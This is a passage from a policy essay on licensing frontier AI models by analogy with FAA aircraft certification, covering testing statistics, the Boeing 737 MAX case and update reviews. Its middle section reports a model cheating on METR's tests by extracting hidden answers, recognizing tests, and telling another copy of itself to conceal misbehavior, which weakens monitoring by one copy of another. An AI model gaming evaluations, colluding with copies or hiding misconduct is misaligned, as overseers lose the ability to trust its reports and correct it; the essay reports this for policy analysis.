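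Even a well-placed licensing threshold may not work for long, because open-weight models follow closely behind the leaders. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on its overall index of ability. On hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, similar in hacking ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The organizations use different tests, so these figures don't show whether the gap is widening again, but every gap they measured for the 2026 models was seven months or less.

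Suppose the agency refuses to let Northlake, the invented developer, release its model Heron because it is too good at breaking into computers. Within about six months, someone else may publish a model that can do the same. If the publisher is American, the agency can require a license for that model too. But a US agency could not stop a Chinese developer such as Z.ai from publishing its models, though it could forbid American companies to use them. CAISI found that the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 allow it to help develop cyberattacks, and anyone with the weights can try to remove those safeguards.

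A six-month delay still helps against hacking, because banks and hospitals with early access to the restricted model can use the time to find and fix their own weaknesses. Nobody can remove people's vulnerability to a biological weapon that quickly, so delay helps there only if governments use it to tighten control of laboratories and prepare vaccines. A license for American frontier models therefore delays the spread of an ability more reliably than it prevents it. The White House's voluntary review provides even less control over open-weight models, because it doesn't cover them so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

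## Are there standards to certify an AI model against?

Even an agency that examined only the largest models, and only for a few catastrophic dangers, would need standards to measure them against. The FAA's standards are published requirements with accepted ways of showing that a product meets them. No comparable standard existed in late 2026 for the dangers that most worry supporters of AI licensing.

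### One in a billion

Section 25.1309 of Part 25, the FAA's code for airliners, requires that a catastrophic system failure be "extremely improbable" and that no single fault cause one. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance document called an advisory circular, explains how a manufacturer can show compliance. It sorts failures by their effects and sets a probability limit for each class. The last column of the table gives the matching level in DO-178C, the industry standard for aircraft software.

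| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | About 1 in 1 billion | A |

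The figure of one in a billion came from accident records. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, the world had roughly four aircraft accidents per million flight hours in the 1970s. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, that made four per ten million hours, and the new goal was fewer than one. A large aircraft has perhaps 100 possible failures that could be catastrophic, so each gets a hundredth of the total:

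10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Suppose a manufacturer designs the computers that move an airliner's elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. Losing all of these computers would be catastrophic, so the manufacturer must assume that any one part can fail, however reliable it is, and it installs a second computer. It draws a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If each computer fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion. The manufacturer has to justify the assumption of independence. If both computers share a power supply, the FAA treats the loss of that supply as a single failure.

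This calculation doesn't work for software. A programming error is present from the first flight, and a backup computer running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment. The FAA therefore asks how carefully the manufacturer developed the software, and it demands more care where a failure would do more harm.

For the elevator computers, that means level A of DO-178C. The standard sets objectives for planning, writing and checking the software, describes activities to achieve them, and lists the evidence the developer must keep. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers must connect everything the software does to a documented requirement, and show through tests that it meets each requirement. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision the program makes can affect that decision's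 outcome on its own. A manufacturer that later changes the software must analyze what the change could affect and repeat the relevant checks.

The FAA accepts a calculated probability only as a supplement to engineering judgment, and it doesn't require one for everything. It exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the probability limits because too many different events can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. The agency also considers the probability of mistakes by pilots and mechanics infeasible to calculate.

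### Who writes the standards

Two membership organizations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, wrote DO-178C, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the methods for analyzing whole systems. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a staff of 12, about 500 member organizations and some 5,000 experts, who wrote or revised standards in 48 active working groups. EUROCAE does more than half of its work jointly with RTCA.

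These standards have no legal force of their own. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. A manufacturer may propose another method, but if it chooses DO-178C, it must follow the standard in all applicable respects. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), issued by Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, accepts the same standard on similar terms and requires any alternative to make the software equally safe.

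The companies that will have to meet a standard therefore write much of it. This gives regulators expertise they couldn't afford to employ, but it also creates an obvious conflict of interest. The FAA limits the conflict by deciding which standards to accept and by asking for more evidence when a method proves inadequate. The large number of experts probably helps too, because suppliers, airlines and rival manufacturers can object to a draft that favors one company. This check may be weaker for frontier AI, because far fewer companies have built a frontier model.

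### What testing alone can prove

A manufacturer could in theory skip the analysis and simply fly the aircraft until the number of failures settled the question. Suppose that a system has a probability p of failing in each trial and gets through n independent trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence, set that chance to 5 percent:

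(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show a rate below one in a billion per hour. The world's airlines would take about 31 years to fly that many hours, at the 2025 rate of 38.7 million flights a year and assuming an average of two and a half hours per flight. The 300 hours of reliability flying that the FAA requires for an airliner with a new type of engine would, on their own, show only that the failure rate is below about one per 100 hours, which is ten million times the limit.

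The FAA accepts in its guidance that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can list all its states, or impractical, because there are too many. Fault trees and development standards cover most of what testing cannot. A manufacturer can test one computer long enough to show that it fails rarely, then calculate how rarely two will fail together.

The same rule applies to an AI model. If testers send a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses them all, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or 10,000 failures in a million comparable requests. The rate may be much lower, even zero, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. One failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 percent.

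AI developers have one advantage here. They can run three million automated trials far more easily than a manufacturer can fly three billion hours, and three million clean trials would bring the limit down to one in a million. But the calculation holds only under several assumptions:

- The trials are independent. If the 300 requests are really ten questions, each in thirty phrasings that make no difference to the model, there are only ten trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 26 percent.
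- The test requests resemble the ones that people will send.
- The model and its filters stay the same after the test.
- The testers recognize every failure.
- The model behaves in a test as it does in use.

The second assumption does not hold for misuse, because people who want help with a weapon look for wording that works rather than sending random requests. Once someone finds that wording, others can copy it. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit does not help here, because the outside events that manufacturers must analyze, such as lightning and bird strikes, do not include sabotage. An agency would need another measure for misuse, such as how much a model improves a novice's chances of success.

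Developers can borrow some of aviation's design analysis by adding a second safeguard. Suppose a model answers at most one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate filter misses at most one dangerous answer in 1,000. If these failures are independent, at most one dangerous request in a million gets a dangerous answer. The developer could support each figure with about 3,000 trials without a failure, instead of testing the combination three million times. But the same clever phrasing may fool both the model and the filter, especially if the filter is itself a model trained on similar data. The combined failure rate could then be close to one in 1,000. Aircraft engineers can check whether two computers share a power supply, but developers have no equivalent way to check for shared weaknesses.

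### What a model's certificate would lack

The FAA and the manufacturer agree on what counts as catastrophic before they argue about how likely it is. AI policy has no such agreed scale of harm. Anthropic's June framework defines a catastrophic risk as one that would contribute to "significant death, injury, or damage" but gives no numbers, though its later draft bill does. OpenAI's blueprint attaches several duties to "severe risk" but, as Khan points out, never defines the term. She expects the blueprint's term "critical safety incident" to cause similar trouble. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

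Even with an agreed scale, an agency would have to choose a unit. Flight hours suit aircraft because the danger to passengers grows with time in the air. If a popular AI model answers a billion requests a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion requests would permit one every day. Limiting catastrophes to one a century would require fewer than one per 36 trillion requests. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take three centuries without a catastrophe.

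Tests of AI models also go out of date much faster than tests of aircraft. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, was the most widely used test of AI for some years. *Certified Safe* notes that no model trained before 2020 did significantly better than guessing on it, yet by 2024 the best models matched human experts. By then the test could no longer distinguish between the best models. An agency that wrote MMLU into a standard would have had to replace the test within a few years.

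METR had a different difficulty when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in tests by METR (2026), which detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. METR's result depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

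| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If a law required a license for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the line under METR's usual rule and above it under the others. Testers could defend either choice, because cheating is a failure to do the task as set but may also take considerable skill. METR thinks the amount of cheating can also depend on how testers word the instructions, so two competent laboratories might get different results from the same model.

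METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. FAA engineers also use judgment when their calculations are uncertain, but they can draw on decades of service records from similar aircraft.

Analyzing the model's internal workings would make up for weak tests, as it does in aviation, but nobody can yet trace a frontier model's behavior through its weights. OpenAI did give METR the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, which can reveal an intention to cheat. The notes are useful partly because OpenAI avoids training the model on what they contain, since a model penalized for revealing such intentions might learn to hide them. An agency that relied on this evidence would therefore have to regulate developers' training methods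 too.

GPT-5.6 Sol also showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. This weakens any safety argument that relies on one copy monitoring another, because their failures are no longer independent.

METR found it reassuring that the misbehavior was so obvious, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch something worse. It would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehavior, because training might have taught the model to avoid detection. A clean test record counts in an aircraft manufacturer's favor, but for a model that can recognize a test, it could mean either that the model is safe or that the test has stopped working. METR says traditional pre-release testing can't distinguish these possibilities,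 because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Aviation's own trouble with machine learning

Aviation regulators have met some of these problems in much simpler systems. A manufacturer might want to use a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to recognize other aircraft in a camera image. DO-178C calls for tracing each decision in the software to a requirement, but this isn't possible for a neural network because nobody writes its individual decisions. The network may also be very accurate on average and still fail in rare weather that was missing from its training data.

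SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for AI in aeronautical systems. It first published SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a 61-page list of concerns. SAE International explains that the committee had to work out why existing standards could not be reliably used for AI before writing a new one. The committee followed this with a common vocabulary in December 2024. A draft standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, was open for comment in August and September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025).

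The standard's publication date has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE once gave a target of December 2025. By August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31. Companion documents with explanations and worked examples should follow in mid-2027, as should a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Developers train frontier models partly this way, so even the finished standard may not cover one of their most important training methods.

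The regulators are moving in similar stages. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA separates systems that stop learning before installation from those that keep learning in service, and favors starting with low-risk uses. EASA began its machine learning guidance with applications that enhance what people can do and those that work alongside them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that EASA made its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025 and closed comments in March 2026. By September, EASA had not published its responses, and a second proposal was still to come.

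EASA has begun working on individual products before completing a full code. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that an EASA official thought that in early 2026 the agency might certify an AI system for detecting other aircraft, with continuing safety assessment once it was in service. Such a system has one task and known operating conditions, and pilots can still look for other aircraft themselves.

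Experienced aviation regulators and manufacturers have spent seven years working on a standard for learned software much narrower than a frontier model. They could take that long because airliners fly well without neural networks in their critical systems, and a cautious regulator can refuse to allow such networks until a standard exists.

### How far AI standards have got

CAISI has more practical experience with frontier models than most public bodies, but when it examined GPT-5.6, there was no published passing mark. Khan argues that researchers lack agreed methods even for testing the risks of cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which developers have tested for longer than loss of control.

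Secrecy makes standards for AI harder to develop. Aviation experts circulate their drafts widely, and anyone who registers can comment, but far fewer people can check a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities if the test has to stay secret. Khan adds that the government's classified knowledge is an asset, but the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to test models with it don't yet exist in usable form.

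European standards bodies have made the most progress on security. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes ETSI EN 304 223, which the European telecommunications standards institute released in January. The standard sets out 13 principles covering an AI system from design to end of life, and it addresses attacks such as data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from. An inspector could check much of this today, but a developer could meet every security requirement and still sell a model that gives customers dangerous help.

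The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a safety standard. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test their most capable models for several severe risks, including loss of control and help with weapons, and to report the results to the EU's AI Office. They must also state in advance what level of risk they will accept. But they propose that level themselves, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can't choose its own limit for catastrophic failures. Khan notes that the code, American state laws, voluntary commitments and CAISI's work don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, but she thinks Congress could use the code's disclosure rules as a starting point for its own.

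### Would a license bring the standards into being?

Some supporters of licensing would pass the law first, because companies have little reason to agree on demanding tests until they need them to sell a product. Aviation offers some evidence for this. Congress passed the first federal aviation licensing law in 1926, and the Commerce Department approved its first aircraft design the next year, decades before anyone wrote a software standard. Section 25.1309 had probability terms from 1970, but the FAA first explained how to show that a design met them in *System Design Analysis* (1982).

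Drug regulation developed in the same order. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine after its own laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe, but *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA did not get the power to require clinical trials of safety and effectiveness until 1962.

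These histories support acting before the standards are complete, but they don't show that a regulator can start with almost none. In 1927, engineers could already load a wing until it broke, and in 1937 an outside laboratory found the poison as soon as it tested for toxicity. During the twelve years before the FAA put numbers on its probability terms, manufacturers still had the older rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. The closest precedent for AI is the machine-learning standard, which is still unfinished after seven years even though the licensing system already existed.

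Opponents reply that a license without standards becomes either paperwork or a matter of official discretion. The yearly audits in OpenAI's blueprint, for example, could become paperwork because they would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, and a developer with an undemanding framework would pass. Outside testing is not yet a reliable substitute. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions based on confidential information, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, and Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't exist.

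The danger of discretion became real in June 2026, when, as Dean Ball complained, nobody knew what a developer had to do to get permission. Khan also sees a risk in letting an agency keep revising its requirements, because the companies with the most technical knowledge will have the most influence over the revisions. She would require the agency to give public notice, take comments and explain each change. These procedures would make its discretion more accountable, but researchers would still need to develop the missing tests.

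Opponents currently have the better argument against a license that depends on a finished model passing or failing, but their case is weaker against a license based on the developer's precautions. The way the FAA regulates evacuation equipment is a useful precedent, because the agency requires specific features where it can't calculate a probability. An AI agency could likewise require a developer to isolate its test systems, protect its model weights, maintain a working way to shut down its agents, and report incidents. Inspectors could check these precautions without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

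Congress could combine such requirements with funding and deadlines for developing tests of the models themselves. It would also have to decide what happens when a test is inconclusive, as METR's was. If an inconclusive result prevents release, a law passed before the tests exist could amount to a ban on the most capable models. If the developer may release the model anyway, the agency will have to rely on the precautions and on what it learns after release.

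## What does the Boeing 737 MAX show about the FAA as a model?

The FAA has the detailed standards that an AI agency would lack, and it approved the Boeing 737 MAX under them in March 2017. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Anyone who wants to copy the FAA has to explain why it certified that design.

Two official inquiries examined the approval. Democratic congressional staff collected about 600,000 pages of records for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA also set up a panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which reported its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Former NTSB chairman Christopher Hart led the panel, whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

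### One sensor and two crashes

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It did so when a sensor showed too high an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one, so if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

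The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS forced the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches. On October 29, 2018, a different crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea 13 minutes into the flight, killing all 189 people aboard.

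On March 10, 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after the plane left the ground. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

Both airlines were accused of poor maintenance, and some people blamed the pilots. Lion Air's mechanic offered photographs as proof of his repair, but Indonesian investigators rejected them because they showed a different aircraft. But each captain had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours, according to the House committee. A design that requires a flawless response when a single sensor fails leaves little room for ordinary mistakes.

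### What Boeing knew and what reached the FAA

Some Boeing employees had noticed the weaknesses in MCAS years before the crashes, but the committee found that they passed on little of what they knew.

| Date | Inside Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | No record that Boeing shared this |
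| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training | No evidence that anyone shared the reasoning |
| March 2016 | Managers approve a redesign that lets MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speed | Officials agree to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, unaware of the redesign |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, staff raise concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | The Boeing employee who represented the FAA did not report the concerns |
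| August 2017 | Boeing learns that a warning meant to show when the two sensors disagree doesn't work on most of the fleet | Boeing acknowledged the fault only after the first crash |

Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the simulator result. It recorded the result in at least six internal documents, and four of the employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew about it.

The result mattered because Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move

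4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. In ten seconds it could move more than twice as far. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know that a malfunction is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no study that supported it, and research by NASA found that airline pilots often take much longer, even when they expect a problem.

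Boeing also made the reliability target easier to meet. It classed the dangerous kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, which meant a limit of one in 10 million. It then counted only a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the flight conditions where the failure mattered. MCAS itself therefore had to achieve only

10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴,

or one failure in 10,000. The panel objected that this was not a standard method, and that Boeing had taken the one-in-1,000 figure from guidance for choosing flight tests.

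The classification mattered even more than the arithmetic. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the FAA's rule against catastrophic single faults would have prevented MCAS from relying on one sensor. The rule was sound, but Boeing made the initial judgment about whether it applied, and the FAA didn't adequately check that judgment.

### Why the FAA missed the danger

Boeing asked the FAA to amend the 737's existing type certificate to cover the MAX, rather than issue a new one. The agency had first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the design's twelfth derivative. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must generally show that the changed parts of an aircraft, and any parts the changes affect, meet current standards, while other parts can stay under older ones. The manufacturer can also ask for an exception where a newer standard would add little safety or be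 impractical. Boeing used such an exception to avoid installing a modern system that helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first.

The rule saves a manufacturer from proving again that an unchanged door or wheel is safe. It works less well when many small changes interact. The joint panel found that the FAA had followed the rule, but that it didn't adequately address cumulative effects or how pilots would cope. Boeing had revised many of its documents from those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was spread across several of them. Different FAA offices saw different pieces, and nobody assessed the system as a whole.

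Delegation made this worse, because the FAA had given Boeing a standing authorization to certify much of its own work through a unit of about 1,500 people at the company. The FAA office that supervised the unit had 45 people, including 24 engineers. It covered five families of Boeing aircraft and also did its own certification work. At the start of the MAX project, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40 percent of the certification plans, and it handed over more later, including safety documents on MCAS.

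The panel thought that delegation, which most aviation authorities use, could be safe even when extensive, as long as it was properly supervised. But in the MAX's case, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The panel believed that the design would probably have improved if the agency had been involved in certifying MCAS.

The employees who represented the FAA were also under pressure. Boeing paid them, and its procedures required them to try to settle a problem internally before taking it to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure".

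Boeing had a financial reason to make the MAX seem familiar. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required it to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the penalty could have reached nearly $400 million. Boeing therefore made avoiding simulator training a design objective. Within hours of approving a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, although the committee could not establish whether the two decisions were connected.

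The committee's staff concluded that the FAA suffered from regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. They found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's specialists at Boeing's request, including in a dispute over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much. The committee's report came from one party's staff, and the joint panel put more weight on poor communication and a shortage of experienced engineers. Both explanations could be true, because an office with too few specialists has to trust the company it supervises.

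### Grounding, reform and a second failure

After the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive on November 7, 2018. It told pilots what to do if the stabilizer moved by itself, but it did not name MCAS, and the fleet kept flying. The agency grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. By then, China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

The grounding lasted until November 2020. The FAA's (2021) list of the safety issues it had reviewed starts with the reliance on a single sensor, followed by MCAS's repeated commands. Boeing changed the software so that it compares both sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly.

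Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and how those systems can fail. The FAA must approve each of the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids the manufacturer to interfere with their work. The law also added requirements for documenting safety assessments and evaluating human factors (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries*, 2026).

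The panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in January 2024 exposed a different weakness. In 2019, the FAA had taken away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, so FAA inspectors were signing them when Boeing delivered that aircraft without four bolts. Ending delegation at this last step of production was not enough to catch a mistake made earlier in the factory and by then hidden behind the cabin wall.

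The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. Werner (2026), in *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe*, reported that the limit had since risen to 47. A production cap is an unusually useful penalty because it costs the company money and also reduces the pressure to hurry.

Boeing has also regained much of its authority. According to the FAA (2026), FAA and Boeing inspectors began issuing certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks in September 2025. Both groups found comparable production quality over eight months, so the agency returned the whole task to Boeing on July 20, 2026. This finding is better evidence than a promise to improve, though Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing the results. The travel blog View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* reports that the Transportation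 Department's inspector general found no objective criteria behind an earlier attempt to restore the authority in 2023. The FAA will continue to inspect and audit the production lines.

On October 20, 2026, the FAA certified the largest version, the MAX 10, nearly a decade after Boeing introduced it. The FAA required an enhanced angle-of-attack sensor and again granted approval by amending the type certificate. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) describes the MAX 10 as the first commercial aircraft to meet the 2020 law in full. Boeing expects to start deliveries in 2027, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). By late 2026, the FAA still used delegation and amended certificates, but it supervised both more closely.

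### Does the case count against licensing AI?

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has used the MAX crashes to warn AI designers against automation that users don't know about and can't easily control. His warning is about product design, but the crashes also support an argument against licensing. The FAA had regulated aircraft for decades and still depended on Boeing to explain what its software did. An AI agency would start with less experience, and the companies it regulated would have a larger advantage in knowledge.

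An FAA engineer can learn about flight controls at a university, from other manufacturers or from accident records. But most people who have trained a frontier model work for one of a few developers. Those developers also have the training records and most of the necessary computers. Even METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in depended on records that OpenAI supplied. If the FAA could miss the importance of MCAS, which was software that followed written instructions, an AI agency could easily miss a dangerous ability that the developer itself didn't fully understand. The license might then lead the public to trust the model more.

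An AI agency would have one advantage over the FAA. The FAA can't build its own MAX, but a developer can give an agency a complete copy of a model, and the agency can run thousands of tests on it without the developer present. That helps only if Congress gives the agency the legal right to the copy, enough computing power, and staff who know what to look for.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the crashes happened where independent review was missing. The FAA had first assigned review of the MCAS safety documents to its own engineers, then handed it back to Boeing. The FAA's power over certificates also let it force a redesign, which an agency that could only publish advice could not have done. It kept the whole fleet grounded in the United States for 20 months, until Boeing changed the design.

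The FAA did not use its power to ground the MAX after the first crash, and 157 more people died in the second. Some of the failures also happened within the rules, since the agency had followed the Changed Product Rule and Boeing was allowed to keep its simulator result private. The FAA and Boeing both maintained that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The House committee answered that if two compliant aircraft could crash within five months, the regulations needed repair.

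The 737 MAX case counts heavily against an AI agency with a small staff that reviews summaries written by the developer. It is a weaker argument against licensing in general, because with no approval process at all, Boeing would have had the same commercial reasons to play down MCAS and fewer people to persuade. Foreign regulators provided a second check when the FAA hesitated, but AI has no comparable group of authorities able to judge the same model independently.

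### When should an updated model need new approval?

The MAX case suggests that a developer should not be able to decide alone whether a change counts as new. Boeing's staff understood that describing MCAS as part of an existing system would reduce scrutiny, and the rules for changed designs can make an update more attractive than a new product. An AI developer would have a similar reason to call a more capable model a minor release. The agency should therefore see every update and decide which ones need a full review.

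The review should depend on what the model can now do rather than how much of it has changed. MCAS became much more dangerous in 2016, when Boeing let it move the stabilizer further, although the rest of the aircraft stayed largely the same. The AI equivalent would be letting a model run commands on a hospital's computers when it previously only suggested them. The weights might be identical, but a mistake that a person used to catch could now take effect immediately.

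The agency would also have to watch for changes that add up. In the invented example of Heron, the model raised non-experts' success by two percentage points, and the limit was five. Suppose the agency let its developer, Northlake, release any update that added no more than one point to the previous version. After four such updates, the increase could be

2 + 4 × 1 = 6 points,

which is over the limit although every update passed. The agency can avoid this by comparing each version with the original limit, and not only with the version before it.

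The joint panel recommended that aviation regulators assess how each change affects the whole aircraft, and write criteria for when an old design can no longer support the safety advances in newer rules, so that the manufacturer must change the design or apply for a new certificate. Either would be expensive for an airliner, but a developer can repeat thousands of automated tests on a whole model fairly cheaply. An AI agency could therefore require every update to pass all the current automated tests, and reserve trials with volunteers for updates that gain new abilities, new tools or weaker safeguards. It should not let a developer keep using the tests that applied when it approved the first version.

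### How far can an agency rely on the developer's tests?

An AI agency will have to use developers' tests, because developers know their models best and can test them during training. But developers may show the agency only the favorable results. *Certified Safe* proposes that the agency repeat a random sample of the tests, which helps against widespread cheating but does little to catch one concealed failure. If a developer runs 100 tests and hides one bad result, an agency that repeats ten of them at random has only a 10 percent chance of including the test that failed.

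The law should therefore require developers to hand over every result that bears on a serious danger, including results from abandoned tests and earlier versions. Boeing got its simulator result more than four years before the FAA approved the MAX, so a rule that covered only tests of the finished product could have missed it.

The agency should also test the assumptions behind a developer's safety argument, especially those about people. Northlake might argue that Heron's agents are safe because an employee will notice any misbehavior and stop them within a minute. An agent that takes two actions a second will have taken 120 by then, or 1,200 if the employee is busy and needs ten minutes. The agency could check this by arranging a harmless fault on an ordinary working day, without warning the employee. A test that everyone expects would repeat the mistake behind the four-second rule.

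Boeing employees who had doubts about MCAS raised them with colleagues, but the FAA never heard from them. Employees who run an AI developer's tests therefore need a way to report concerns directly to the agency, with legal protection if they do. An outside evaluator that depends on the developer's fees could face similar pressure not to report problems.

Developers could still handle routine checks, such as confirming that a small repair hasn't changed the results of established tests. The agency's own staff should decide whether a new ability is dangerous and whether the safeguards against a catastrophe are adequate, even when the agency is short-staffed. If the agency can't judge a new ability in time, it should postpone approval or allow only a limited release. The delays would be unpopular, but they would show Congress that the agency needed more engineers.

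## Would supervised private bodies do better than an agency?

An AI agency would have to compete for the same small group of engineers as the AI companies, which can pay far more. The main alternative to an FAA-style agency would leave most of the technical work to private experts under government supervision. Some supporters want one regulatory body for the whole industry, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. Others want the government to license competing evaluators, with each developer hiring one.

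### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private organization whose members are broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that membership is mandatory and the industry funds it. FINRA writes rules that have the force of law, inspects its members and penalizes violations. A firm that loses a case can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and then to a federal court.

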